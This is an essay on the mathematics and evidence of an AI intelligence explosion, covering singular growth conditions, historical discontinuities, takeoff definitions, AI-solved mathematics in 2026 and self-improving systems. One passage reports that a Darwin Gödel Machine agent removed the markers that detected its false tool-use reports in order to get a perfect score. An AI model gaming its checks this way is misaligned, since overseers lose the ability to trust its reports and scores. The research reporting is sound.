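This is the same as 1 ÷ ((*p* − 1)*g*), where *g* is the growth rate at the start. With growth starting at 10 percent a year, capability becomes infinite after 10 years if *p* is 2, after 20 years if *p* is 1.5 and after 100 years if *p* is 1.1. If *p* is 1 or less, capability never becomes infinite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves a slightly more general result, that if capability always grows at least as fast as the law with *p* above 1, it becomes infinite no later than this date.

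In models of AI research, *p* rises with the returns to research effort, λ, and falls with the rate at which ideas get harder to find, β. Doubling the research workforce multiplies the speed of progress by 2 to the power λ. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so the workforce grows in proportion to *A*. Then *p* = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Current estimates are consistent with either being larger. Ord points out that *A* in these models is computational efficiency. The models describe a growing number of equally able researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion, and leave out any gains from making each researcher smarter.

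Ord, like Sandberg, is not sure anyone in the field expects growth to reach infinity. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) build on a model by Chan and colleagues. They report that Chan and colleagues treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where the model breaks down. The model of world population left out the number of children people wanted, which became the dominant factor about sixty years before the critical date.

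### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. The power law excludes such cases, because it reaches infinity for every *p* above 1. The more general equation d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) includes them, because it allows the speed of improvement to depend on *A* in any way, as long as it stays positive.

Time is distance divided by speed, so a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*). Adding up all the gains from the starting level to infinity gives the total time:

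*t*\* = ∫ d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Otherwise, *A* has a finite value on every date, however fast it grows.

The function *A* log *A* fails this condition. It grows faster than *A*, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising and growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1 ÷ (*A* log *A*) is log(log *A*), which increases without limit, so *A* never reaches infinity at a finite date. If *A* starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and a number with 21 digits after three. This is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil believed he saw in the history of computing. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this function to a power above 1 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

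Ord suggests how research might follow this curve. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises with the size of the community, in proportion to log *A*. Total progress is then proportional to *A* log *A*. Squaring the logarithm, or replacing *A* log *A* with *A* to the power 1.001, is enough to make growth singular. But if ideas get harder to find, growth could easily fall below this range.

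Because the boundary is so fine, rising growth rates are weak evidence of a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Someone who assumed a power law would conclude that the measure would reach infinity at a finite date. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, *A* would grow roughly as *e* to the power 0.05*t*², with *t* in months, which is finite on every date.

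To detect runaway growth, Jafari and colleagues want AI developers to estimate *p* from their own records of capability and resources, and to shut systems down automatically if it crosses a threshold. Ord objects that records cover only a limited range of *A*, while the blow-up condition depends on the whole range up to infinity. A measured *p* above 1 is some evidence for singular growth, but it can neither confirm nor rule it out unless the form of the equation is already known. The population forecast supports Ord's objection, because it used two thousand years of data with an exponent near 2, and the relationship still broke down within a few years of publication. An automatic shutdown might still be sensible, since growth can be dangerous without being singular.

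### Why each round has to get shorter

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to finish a round of work, such as designing and training a successor, before the gains can feed back. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to matter for most purposes, but rounds of AI development can last months or years.

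In the discrete version of the growth law, each round adds a gain that depends on the system's current level, *A*. If the gain is *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the first six values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In continuous time, the same law reaches infinity after one unit of time. With rounds of fixed length it never does, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. This is true even if the gain is much larger than *A*².

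Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- **The generation times have a finite sum.** Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many parts.
- **The gains have an infinite sum.** *A* must eventually pass every finite level, however slowly.

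If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so *A* is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, *A* stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and *A* passes every finite level before then.

Growth does not reach infinity at a finite date if either condition fails, however strongly the other holds. Suppose the first round takes a year and the *n*th takes 1/*n* of a year. A million rounds take only about 14 years, but the total time has no limit as rounds are added. *A* therefore stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by 2 to the power *A*. Now suppose the *n*th round takes 1 ÷ *n*¹·⁰¹ years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The rounds take just over 100 years in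 total, and *A* reaches infinity at the end of that time.

This pair also shows that a singular process can grow more slowly at first than one that never reaches infinity. If *A* starts at 1 in both cases, after four rounds, or about two years, the process that never reaches infinity has produced a number with 620 digits, while the singular process has reached about 3. The theorem classifies growth by how it ends, but people living through it would care far more about the next few years. Ord makes a related point about risk, which is that if AI systems sped up research tenfold and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

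Generation time is also different from doubling time, which is how long *A* takes to double. Suppose every round in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 lasts a year. The first round doubles *A*, so the doubling time is 12 months. The second triples it, so the doubling time falls to 7.6 months, and by the fourth round it is 2.2 months. The doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at a year. A falling doubling time therefore indicates super-exponential growth, but not necessarily singular growth.

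### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI research, described a feedback loop in 1985 that meets both of Ord's conditions. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Solomonoff imagined that AI systems took over the work of keeping this going. Since they ran on the computers they were improving, each doubling in speed would make them think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is:

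2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 1,048,576 times |

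Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, as in von Foerster's forecast. In continuous time, the example follows the growth law with *p* equal to 2. The percentage gain from each round never increases, so all of the acceleration comes from shorter rounds.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found, in versions he published in 1999 and 2003, that speed need not improve exponentially to reach infinity at a finite date. If the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* as long as the first, and the total is infinite. The boundary between finite and infinite totals lies just above *n*, at *n* × log *n* × log log *n* and so on, the same threshold as in Ord's integral.

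The last two rows of the table show the weak point in the example. In the tenth round, AI systems would have a day and a half to design a generation of computers, manufacture it and move onto it, and in the twentieth they would have two minutes. Faster thinking shortens the design work, but manufacturing still takes time. Ord adds that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital, whereas the example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

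Software can improve without waiting for a factory, but many improvements still have to wait for training. The feedback loops Ord considers range from decades, for replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips, to seconds, for rewriting scaffolding. The shortest loop probably doesn't offer a way around the limit, because scaffolding is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding around the same model is likely to run out of useful changes. Ord thinks AI could shorten many of these loops considerably, but that each would eventually reach a minimum length. If so, growth might be super-exponential for a while but would never reach infinity at a finite date.

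### What a fixed delay does

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 without dividing progress into rounds, in a paper mainly about how uncertain the date of an explosion would be. They started from the continuous growth law and assumed that an improvement strengthens the research workforce only after a deployment delay, *D*, so the speed of progress today depends on how good AI systems were *D* months ago. They proved that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity from this model, no matter how strong the returns to research are.

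If the delay is three months, the workforce during the first three months depends on improvements made before the start. These are finite and already known, so *A* is finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to the next three months, which depend on the first three. Every date comes after finitely many such steps, so *A* is finite at every date. The paper also proves that there is no explosion in a version where improvements arrive at random times.

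Progress is still fast with a delay. In an illustration that Li and colleagues say is not a forecast, *p* is 1.39 and the initial doubling time is 4.5 months. Without a delay, *A* becomes infinite in less than 17 months. With a delay of three months and the same returns to research, *A* is always finite, but in the long run its logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that was a million times as efficient as the first would be about a trillion times as efficient half a year later.

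The proof assumes that all the feedback passes through the delay. As the authors state, it doesn't cover systems with an additional instantaneous channel. It also doesn't cover delays that shrink, and Ord shows that singular growth becomes possible again if the delay falls to zero quickly enough. Both papers therefore leave open how far AI systems can shorten the slowest step that they can't do without.

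### Infinite on one scale and 100 percent on another

A curve can also reach infinity because of how people chose to measure progress. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of the tasks in some set, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point every month.

| Month | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

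The success rate rises in a straight line and stops at 100 percent. The number of tasks per failure follows the same hyperbola as the bottom row of the earlier table for *p*, multiplied by ten. Both columns describe the same system, and the number of tasks per failure reaches infinity in month 10 only because the system stops making mistakes on these tasks.

Ord uses a similar example, the mean time between failures, and calls the result a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained infinities at the event horizon and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that only the one at the horizon came from their choice of coordinates.

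The same caution applies to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Ord considers it similar to a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, however long the task. It could still be bad at creative work or at learning from few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Measures of efficiency are limited in a similar way, because even unlimited computing power might not make a system good at tasks where nobody can check the answers automatically.

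Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date also does so on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings, for example, are based on the logarithm of the odds of winning. A player who gains the same number of rating points every year improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. Neither description is more correct, so it is often unclear whether AI progress on some ability is "really" exponential. But if the odds became infinite on some date, the rating would too, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. The infinity would disappear on a scale with a maximum, such as a percentage.

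### Ceilings, floors and the phases of an explosion

If a measure cannot harmlessly become infinite, something has to end its growth, and the usual suggestion is a ceiling on *A* itself. Ord lists several possible ceilings, some far lower than others. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall well short of the best use of that chip. AI systems might also lack training data for some skills, or improvement might stall early because of a weakness in the system that started the process. An intelligence explosion could therefore end with systems that are far from all-knowing, and two explosions could end at different levels.

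Jafari and colleagues concentrate on limits that engineers can measure. A data centre has a fixed power supply, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how much computation the data centre can do. Memory and the bandwidth between chips set further limits. These limits hold only while the equipment stays the same, so they can rule out runaway growth inside one data centre, but not runaway growth in which AI systems also get more data centres built.

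A minimum generation time limits how fast *A* can grow, but not how large it can get. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount, or exponential if each round multiplies *A* by a fixed factor, which Ord finds quite plausible.

This leads Ord to expect several phases. Suppose that each round doubles *A* and takes human researchers a year. At first, *A* grows exponentially, doubling every year. As AI systems take over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential for a time. If the rounds cannot get shorter than a month, growth then becomes exponential again, with *A* doubling every month and so multiplying by 4,096 every year. Finally, *A* approaches its ceiling and levels off, so the later part of the curve is an S-curve.

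During the second phase, a hyperbola might fit the data well and predict a date when *A* reaches infinity. The prediction would fail once the rounds stopped getting shorter, even if *A* was still far below its ceiling.

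## When faster progress counts as a discontinuity

Whether self-improving AI would break the trend of technological progress depends on what counts as a break. Suppose a technology scores 600 units on some measure of performance and has been gaining 2 units a year. A jump in level would be a new machine that scores 800, after which progress returns to 2 units a year. A lasting rise in the rate would be a change from 2 units a year to 20, without a jump in level. After ten years, the jump would still have taken the technology slightly further, to 820 units against 800, but after twenty years the faster rate would have taken it well ahead, to 1,000 against 840.

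After a change in kind, the old measure of progress stops being useful. The Blue Riband, a title for the fastest liner in regular passenger service across the Atlantic, showed how quickly people could make the crossing until they could fly, and from then on it was only a record for ships.

Writers on the singularity often confuse these ideas. Kurzweil's law is about the rate of progress, as are most reports that AI has sped up research inside AI companies. Vinge's claim about superhuman minds is about a change in kind. "Discontinuity" best describes a jump in level, and researchers have a way to measure its size.

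### Measuring a jump in years

A small research group expanded AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) until 2020 to help judge whether AI might advance suddenly. The investigation measures a jump in progress by how many years early the new level arrived compared with the previous trend. Suppose the last reading, five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend was 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least 10 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

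Subtracting the years that have passed is useful because a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in one step does not count as having jumped.

The calculation needs an old trend, and choosing one takes judgment. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers normally assumed a straight line, or an exponential if the data curved upwards. When progress seemed to have moved to a faster rate, they started a new trend at the third reading. A point off a line drawn through scattered data is not very surprising, so they called a jump "robust" only if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

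Widely spaced readings can also make a faster rate of progress look like a jump. If the technology that starts to gain 20 units a year instead of 2 is measured every year, the first reading shows ten years of progress at the old rate in one year. That is a jump of nine years, which is too small to count. The second reading shows the same jump, and by the third the faster rate has become the trend. With a reading every five years, the first shows 50 years of progress in five, a jump of 45 years.

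### What the historical study found

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of sudden progress, partly by asking the public and by searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. The researchers then looked for data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the price of books. Because they looked specifically for sudden progress, their results are roughly an upper limit on how common it is.

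Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps altogether, 39 of them large, but many appeared in data too thin or irregular to show a clear trend. Only ten events produced a large jump that was also robust. On average, these jumps made up about 14 percent of the total progress in a trend, so most progress came in smaller steps, even though the technologies were picked for their suddenness.

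The best-known of the ten is the nuclear bomb. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A rough calculation from these rounded figures gives about 5,600 years if the trend was exponential, because power had doubled twice in a thousand years and the bomb required about eleven more doublings. If the trend was linear, the same calculation gives about three million years. AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak.

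The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. Until then, the fastest ships had taken over a week to carry one. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a text of more than about 1,400 words still travelled faster by ship. The cable also failed after about a month, and no one laid another working cable for eight years.

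Jumps and faster rates of progress sometimes came together. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the highest temperature at which anything was known to superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance. The jump equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. In other cases only one of the two happened. The land speed record never jumped by as much as ten years of progress, measured against a straight line through all the records, but its yearly gain went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164 around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. The Egyptian pyramids were a huge jump in the height of buildings, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

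### Infinite growth without a jump, and jumps without feedback

Singular growth need not involve a jump because, as Ord points out, the curve passes through every finite level before its final date. Suppose someone measures the earlier example, with *p* equal to 2, at the start, in year 9 and in year 9.9, and assumes an exponential trend. The first tenfold gain took nine years and the second took 0.9 years, so the jump is 8.1 years, too small to count as a discontinuity. Someone who assumed the correct curve would find no jump.

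This happened in shipbuilding. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, it came about 400 years early. But the growth of those warships was close to a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and the warships never jumped ahead by more than ten years. Growth later fell short of that curve. By most measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern*, which had lost money for years.

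A discontinuity does not need a feedback loop either, because steady trends can produce one when a technology crosses a threshold. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump equal to centuries of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but the record for crossing the ocean did not reflect this until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross the Atlantic at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners' trend.

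Some of these jumps are predictable. Grace thinks that anyone following the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have forecast the sudden arrival of intercontinental missiles.

Grace (2015) lists several reasons why progress in AI in particular might jump. A single insight can greatly improve software, developers can use a new algorithm without building a factory, and intelligence might have simple ingredients. Recursive self-improvement is another reason, but the others would apply even if people did all the research.

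### Slow and fast takeoffs

For AI as a whole, researchers usually talk about "takeoff", the change from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. In AI Impacts' summary of his terms, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. This classification doesn't compare a takeoff with past trends, so a two-year takeoff could continue a curve that forecasters had drawn long before, or it could surprise everyone.

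Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The test checks for a stage between today's growth and a one-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times today's rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would produce an economy unlike any that people have known. AI Impacts applied the same test to the past, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard.

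Growth that reaches infinity in finite time can also pass the test. If output doubles in eight years, then in four, two and one, a complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. If each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, output reaches infinity one year after the one-year doubling ends. AISafety.info describes Christiano's own forecast as a slow takeoff that results in hyperbolic growth.

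The test uses world output, which may not follow AI progress closely. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. While the AI part is small, it can grow very quickly without much effect on the total. A commenter on the post gave an example in which AI output triples every year and AI can fully replace human work. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100 percent. Together with ordinary growth, this had already doubled total output, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

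The answer changes if AI output grows faster. If it multiplies by ten every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 12.5 to 125 percent of human output. Over the previous four years, total output had grown by only about an eighth. The takeoff would fail Christiano's test, even though AI output followed the same exponential curve throughout.

### The same chess program on three scales

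AI Impacts also studied chess. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best program on a Swedish ranking list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. That result depends on the logarithmic scale of chess ratings. Ignoring draws, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, and 800 points means a hundred to one.

A program might start level with a fixed opponent, gain 50 points a year for ten years, and then gain 400 in the eleventh year.

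| Measure | Start | Year 10 | Year 11 | Size of the jump on a straight-line trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating lead | 0 | 500 | 900 | 7 years |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 94.7% | 99.4% | None |
| Odds of winning | 1 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 178 to 1 | 94 years |

Every row describes the same program. Its chance of winning rose by 4.8 percentage points in year 11, about as much as in an average year before, because it was already close to 100 percent. Its odds rose by 160, against an average of 1.7 a year, which gives the figure of 94 years. That figure is the least convincing, since the odds had been growing exponentially, and on an exponential trend the jump is again 7 years. The choice between the other two measures depends on what one wants to know, because the program became only slightly more likely to beat that opponent but much more likely to beat far stronger players.

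AI Impacts studied AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. The researchers measured its errors as a fraction, as the logarithm of that fraction and as the inverse of that fraction, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress on any of the three measures. But they had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

### Mathematics in 2026

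The clearest recent candidate for a discontinuity is in pure mathematics. In mid-2025, AI systems were matching the best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

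The size of the jump depends on the old rate used for comparison, which could be the average since 1992 or the rate in the record year. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a third option, based on a list of conjectures on Wikipedia, about half of which were solved within a hundred years.

| Old rate | Time to resolve 32 of 100 problems | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
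| Average from 1992 to 2025, just under 1 a year | More than 34 years | More than 33 years |
| Record year, 4 a year | 8 years | 7½ years |
| Half of all problems every 100 years | 56 years | About 55 years |

The average is the fairest choice, since nobody expected every year to match the record. It gives a moderate discontinuity, which is robust because no earlier year came close. A longer list of problems gives a similar answer. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of the top 300 problems in 2026, while people alone resolved seven. It also reports that the last six months amounted to about 25 years of research.

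The jump would vanish if the problems had been solved at a steady rate and counted every month, because each month would then contain only about six years of progress. But many results came out in batches. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one day in October when OpenAI released results on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. The jump therefore looks sudden partly because many results were published at once and partly because the number of attempts rose hugely. The rise in attempts does not make the jump less real, since nuclear weapons also followed a sharp rise in effort, but it does make the jump weaker evidence of a sudden change in what AI can do.

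A different list of problems shows much less acceleration. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of the problems that Paul Erdős posed, many of them obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts another 177 between September 2025 and mid-October 2026, or about 13 a month. At the earlier rate, those 177 would have taken just under three years instead of just over one. The busiest months were October 2025 and January 2026, well before the surge in djbinder's count. However, the dates show when someone updated the database, which has probably fallen behind, since it recorded only one new solution in the 38 days that included OpenAI's release.

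Neither list shows how much each solution matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes open problems that mathematicians have, for this reason, sorted by significance. The mentions djbinder uses are only a rough measure of significance, since a problem can be famous because it is old or easy to state.

It is harder to establish whether the rate has risen for good. Six months is a short time, and a lasting rise can't be measured with a fixed list of 100 problems anyway. At the recent pace, the remaining 68 would be solved in about 13 months, and the rate would then fall to zero however good AI had become. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a warning that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". A better test would be to keep adding new problems of similar difficulty and track how long they stay unsolved.

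The count also cannot show that AI itself made a jump, or that a feedback loop was at work. Steady improvement could have carried AI systems over the threshold in 2026. A system that can solve only school problems scores zero on a list of famous open problems, just as an aeroplane that could fly only 1,500 miles had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic. A jump in mathematics is also not a jump in technology as a whole. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he had no doubt that some uses would come once people understood the ideas.

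The best reason to think that mathematics has changed in kind also concerns understanding. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis's own second-best theorem takes only a few pages to prove once the right concepts are in place, and the real work was finding them. When people wrote the proofs, the number of solved problems was a fair guide to this kind of work, because someone who solved a famous problem nearly always came to understand it better. AI has weakened that link. According to Techno | Phil | oSoph, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to tens of thousands of pages, and mathematicians are still working through it. The number of solved problems is therefore now a poor measure of how much people understand, though it is still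 a good measure of what AI can prove.

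## What it means for an AI to write its own software, and what has been measured

AI systems proved famous theorems in 2026, but the number of proofs doesn't measure how much those systems contributed to their own development. "AI that writes its own software" can mean anything from routine programming to research on a new model. Whether such work could break the trend of technological progress depends on what it improves, what it leaves unchanged and whether each gain makes the next one easier.

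### Programs that improve programs

Compilers have done a modest version of this for decades. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself. Suppose they add a technique for producing faster programs. The old compiler translates the new source code into a compiler that produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler lacks the technique. The new compiler then translates the same source code into a compiler that also runs fast. A third pass produces an exact copy of the second result. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this as a check, since any difference would point to a mistake. The compiler speeds itself up only once, because it cannot come up with another technique.

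An AI assistant can come up with techniques, but much of the code it writes has nothing to do with AI. For example, building a booking system for a hotel doesn't improve the assistant itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is an agent that rewrites its own scaffolding, the program around its language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads a record of its failures on programming tasks, decides on a change and edits its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it still works, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. The changes included better file-editing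 tools and a step that compares several solutions and picks one.

Improving an agent is itself a programming task, so as the agent got better at programming, it also got better at improving itself. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, the final score was lower. A run took about two weeks, with each round taking only roughly four hours. But the language model's weights never changed, so the agent could only make better use of abilities the model already had.

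AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, goes further by improving code that trains the models it runs on. A person supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, and the best-scoring versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one part of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The faster code helps train the next Gemini, which can then run a better AlphaEvolve, but each round takes months. If every round saved another 1 percent, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time.

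A model that did the research for its successor could change far more, including the network's design, training methods and data. If the successor then took over the research, the gain would feed back into further research. Intelligence explosion arguments are mostly about this case.

| Case | What improves | What stays fixed | Whether the gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that compiles itself | The compiler's speed | Its techniques, which programmers write | Once |
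| Assistant writing ordinary code | A customer's program | The assistant | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffolding | The model's weights and the tests | Yes, within hours |
| AlphaEvolve on training code | The cost of training the next model | The current model and the scoring test | Yes, slightly, after months |
| Model researching its successor | Potentially all of the software | The chips, at first, and any goals that people set | Yes, if the successor continues the research |

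### Changing only after a proof

The name "Darwin Gödel Machine" refers to the Gödel machine, a much stricter idea that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worth making. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and a measure of success. While one part works on ordinary problems, another searches for a proof that some rewrite would lead to more success than leaving the code as it is. When the program finds such a proof, it makes the change, which may replace the proof-searching part.

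The comparison is demanding, because leaving the code alone includes the option of searching for a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concluded that any change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms. But the machine might never find a proof. Nobody can prove that a new way of training a neural network will make it better at programming, so researchers test it. Some useful changes may have no proof at all, because the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

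Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with tests, which makes improvement possible in practice but gives up the guarantee. In one experiment, they wanted an agent to stop falsely reporting that it had used tools. The agent removed the markers they used to detect false reports, and so earned a perfect score without solving the problem. A feedback loop that relies on tests can raise scores without improving what people care about.

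### What the "self" is

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, "self-improvement" is close to literally true, because the agent edits its own code. The term is less accurate for a model that trains its successor, because the old model stays the same and the improvements go to a different set of weights. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is, and cites a technical paper that treats any such loop as a bet that an automatic signal can replace human judgment. A program that speeds up code can use running time as its signal, but it is much harder to find an automatic signal for whether a research question is worth asking.

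Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model can produce the variety of ideas needed for improvement. Copies with the same training may settle on the same ideas. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weak agents in its archive partly to prevent this, though all its agents use the same model.

Whether the successor is "the same" AI makes no difference to the speed of progress. If each model builds a better one, each generation is better than the last even though no individual model improves. But it does matter what counts as part of the system that improves itself. At an AI company in 2026, that system includes thousands of chips and the researchers who choose the problems, so how fast it improves depends on them too.

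### How much of the code AI writes

AI companies have published figures on how much code AI systems write, how much faster their research is going and, less often, how fast the resulting models are improving.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code added to its shared codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

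OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the work of agents by time. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, their total had been below that of the human staff. The median researcher, ranked by use, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices. These figures measure what went into the work, so a day an agent spends on a useless experiment counts as much as a day it spends on a breakthrough.

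OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude writes much of the code and engineers direct and review its work. So AI can write most of the code while people still take part in much of the work.

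### What AI systems can do as researchers

Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Mythos Preview's result is superhuman performance at the kind of work AlphaEvolve does. But the speedup depends on how much waste the original code contains, so real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times as fast.

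In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic had a group of agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

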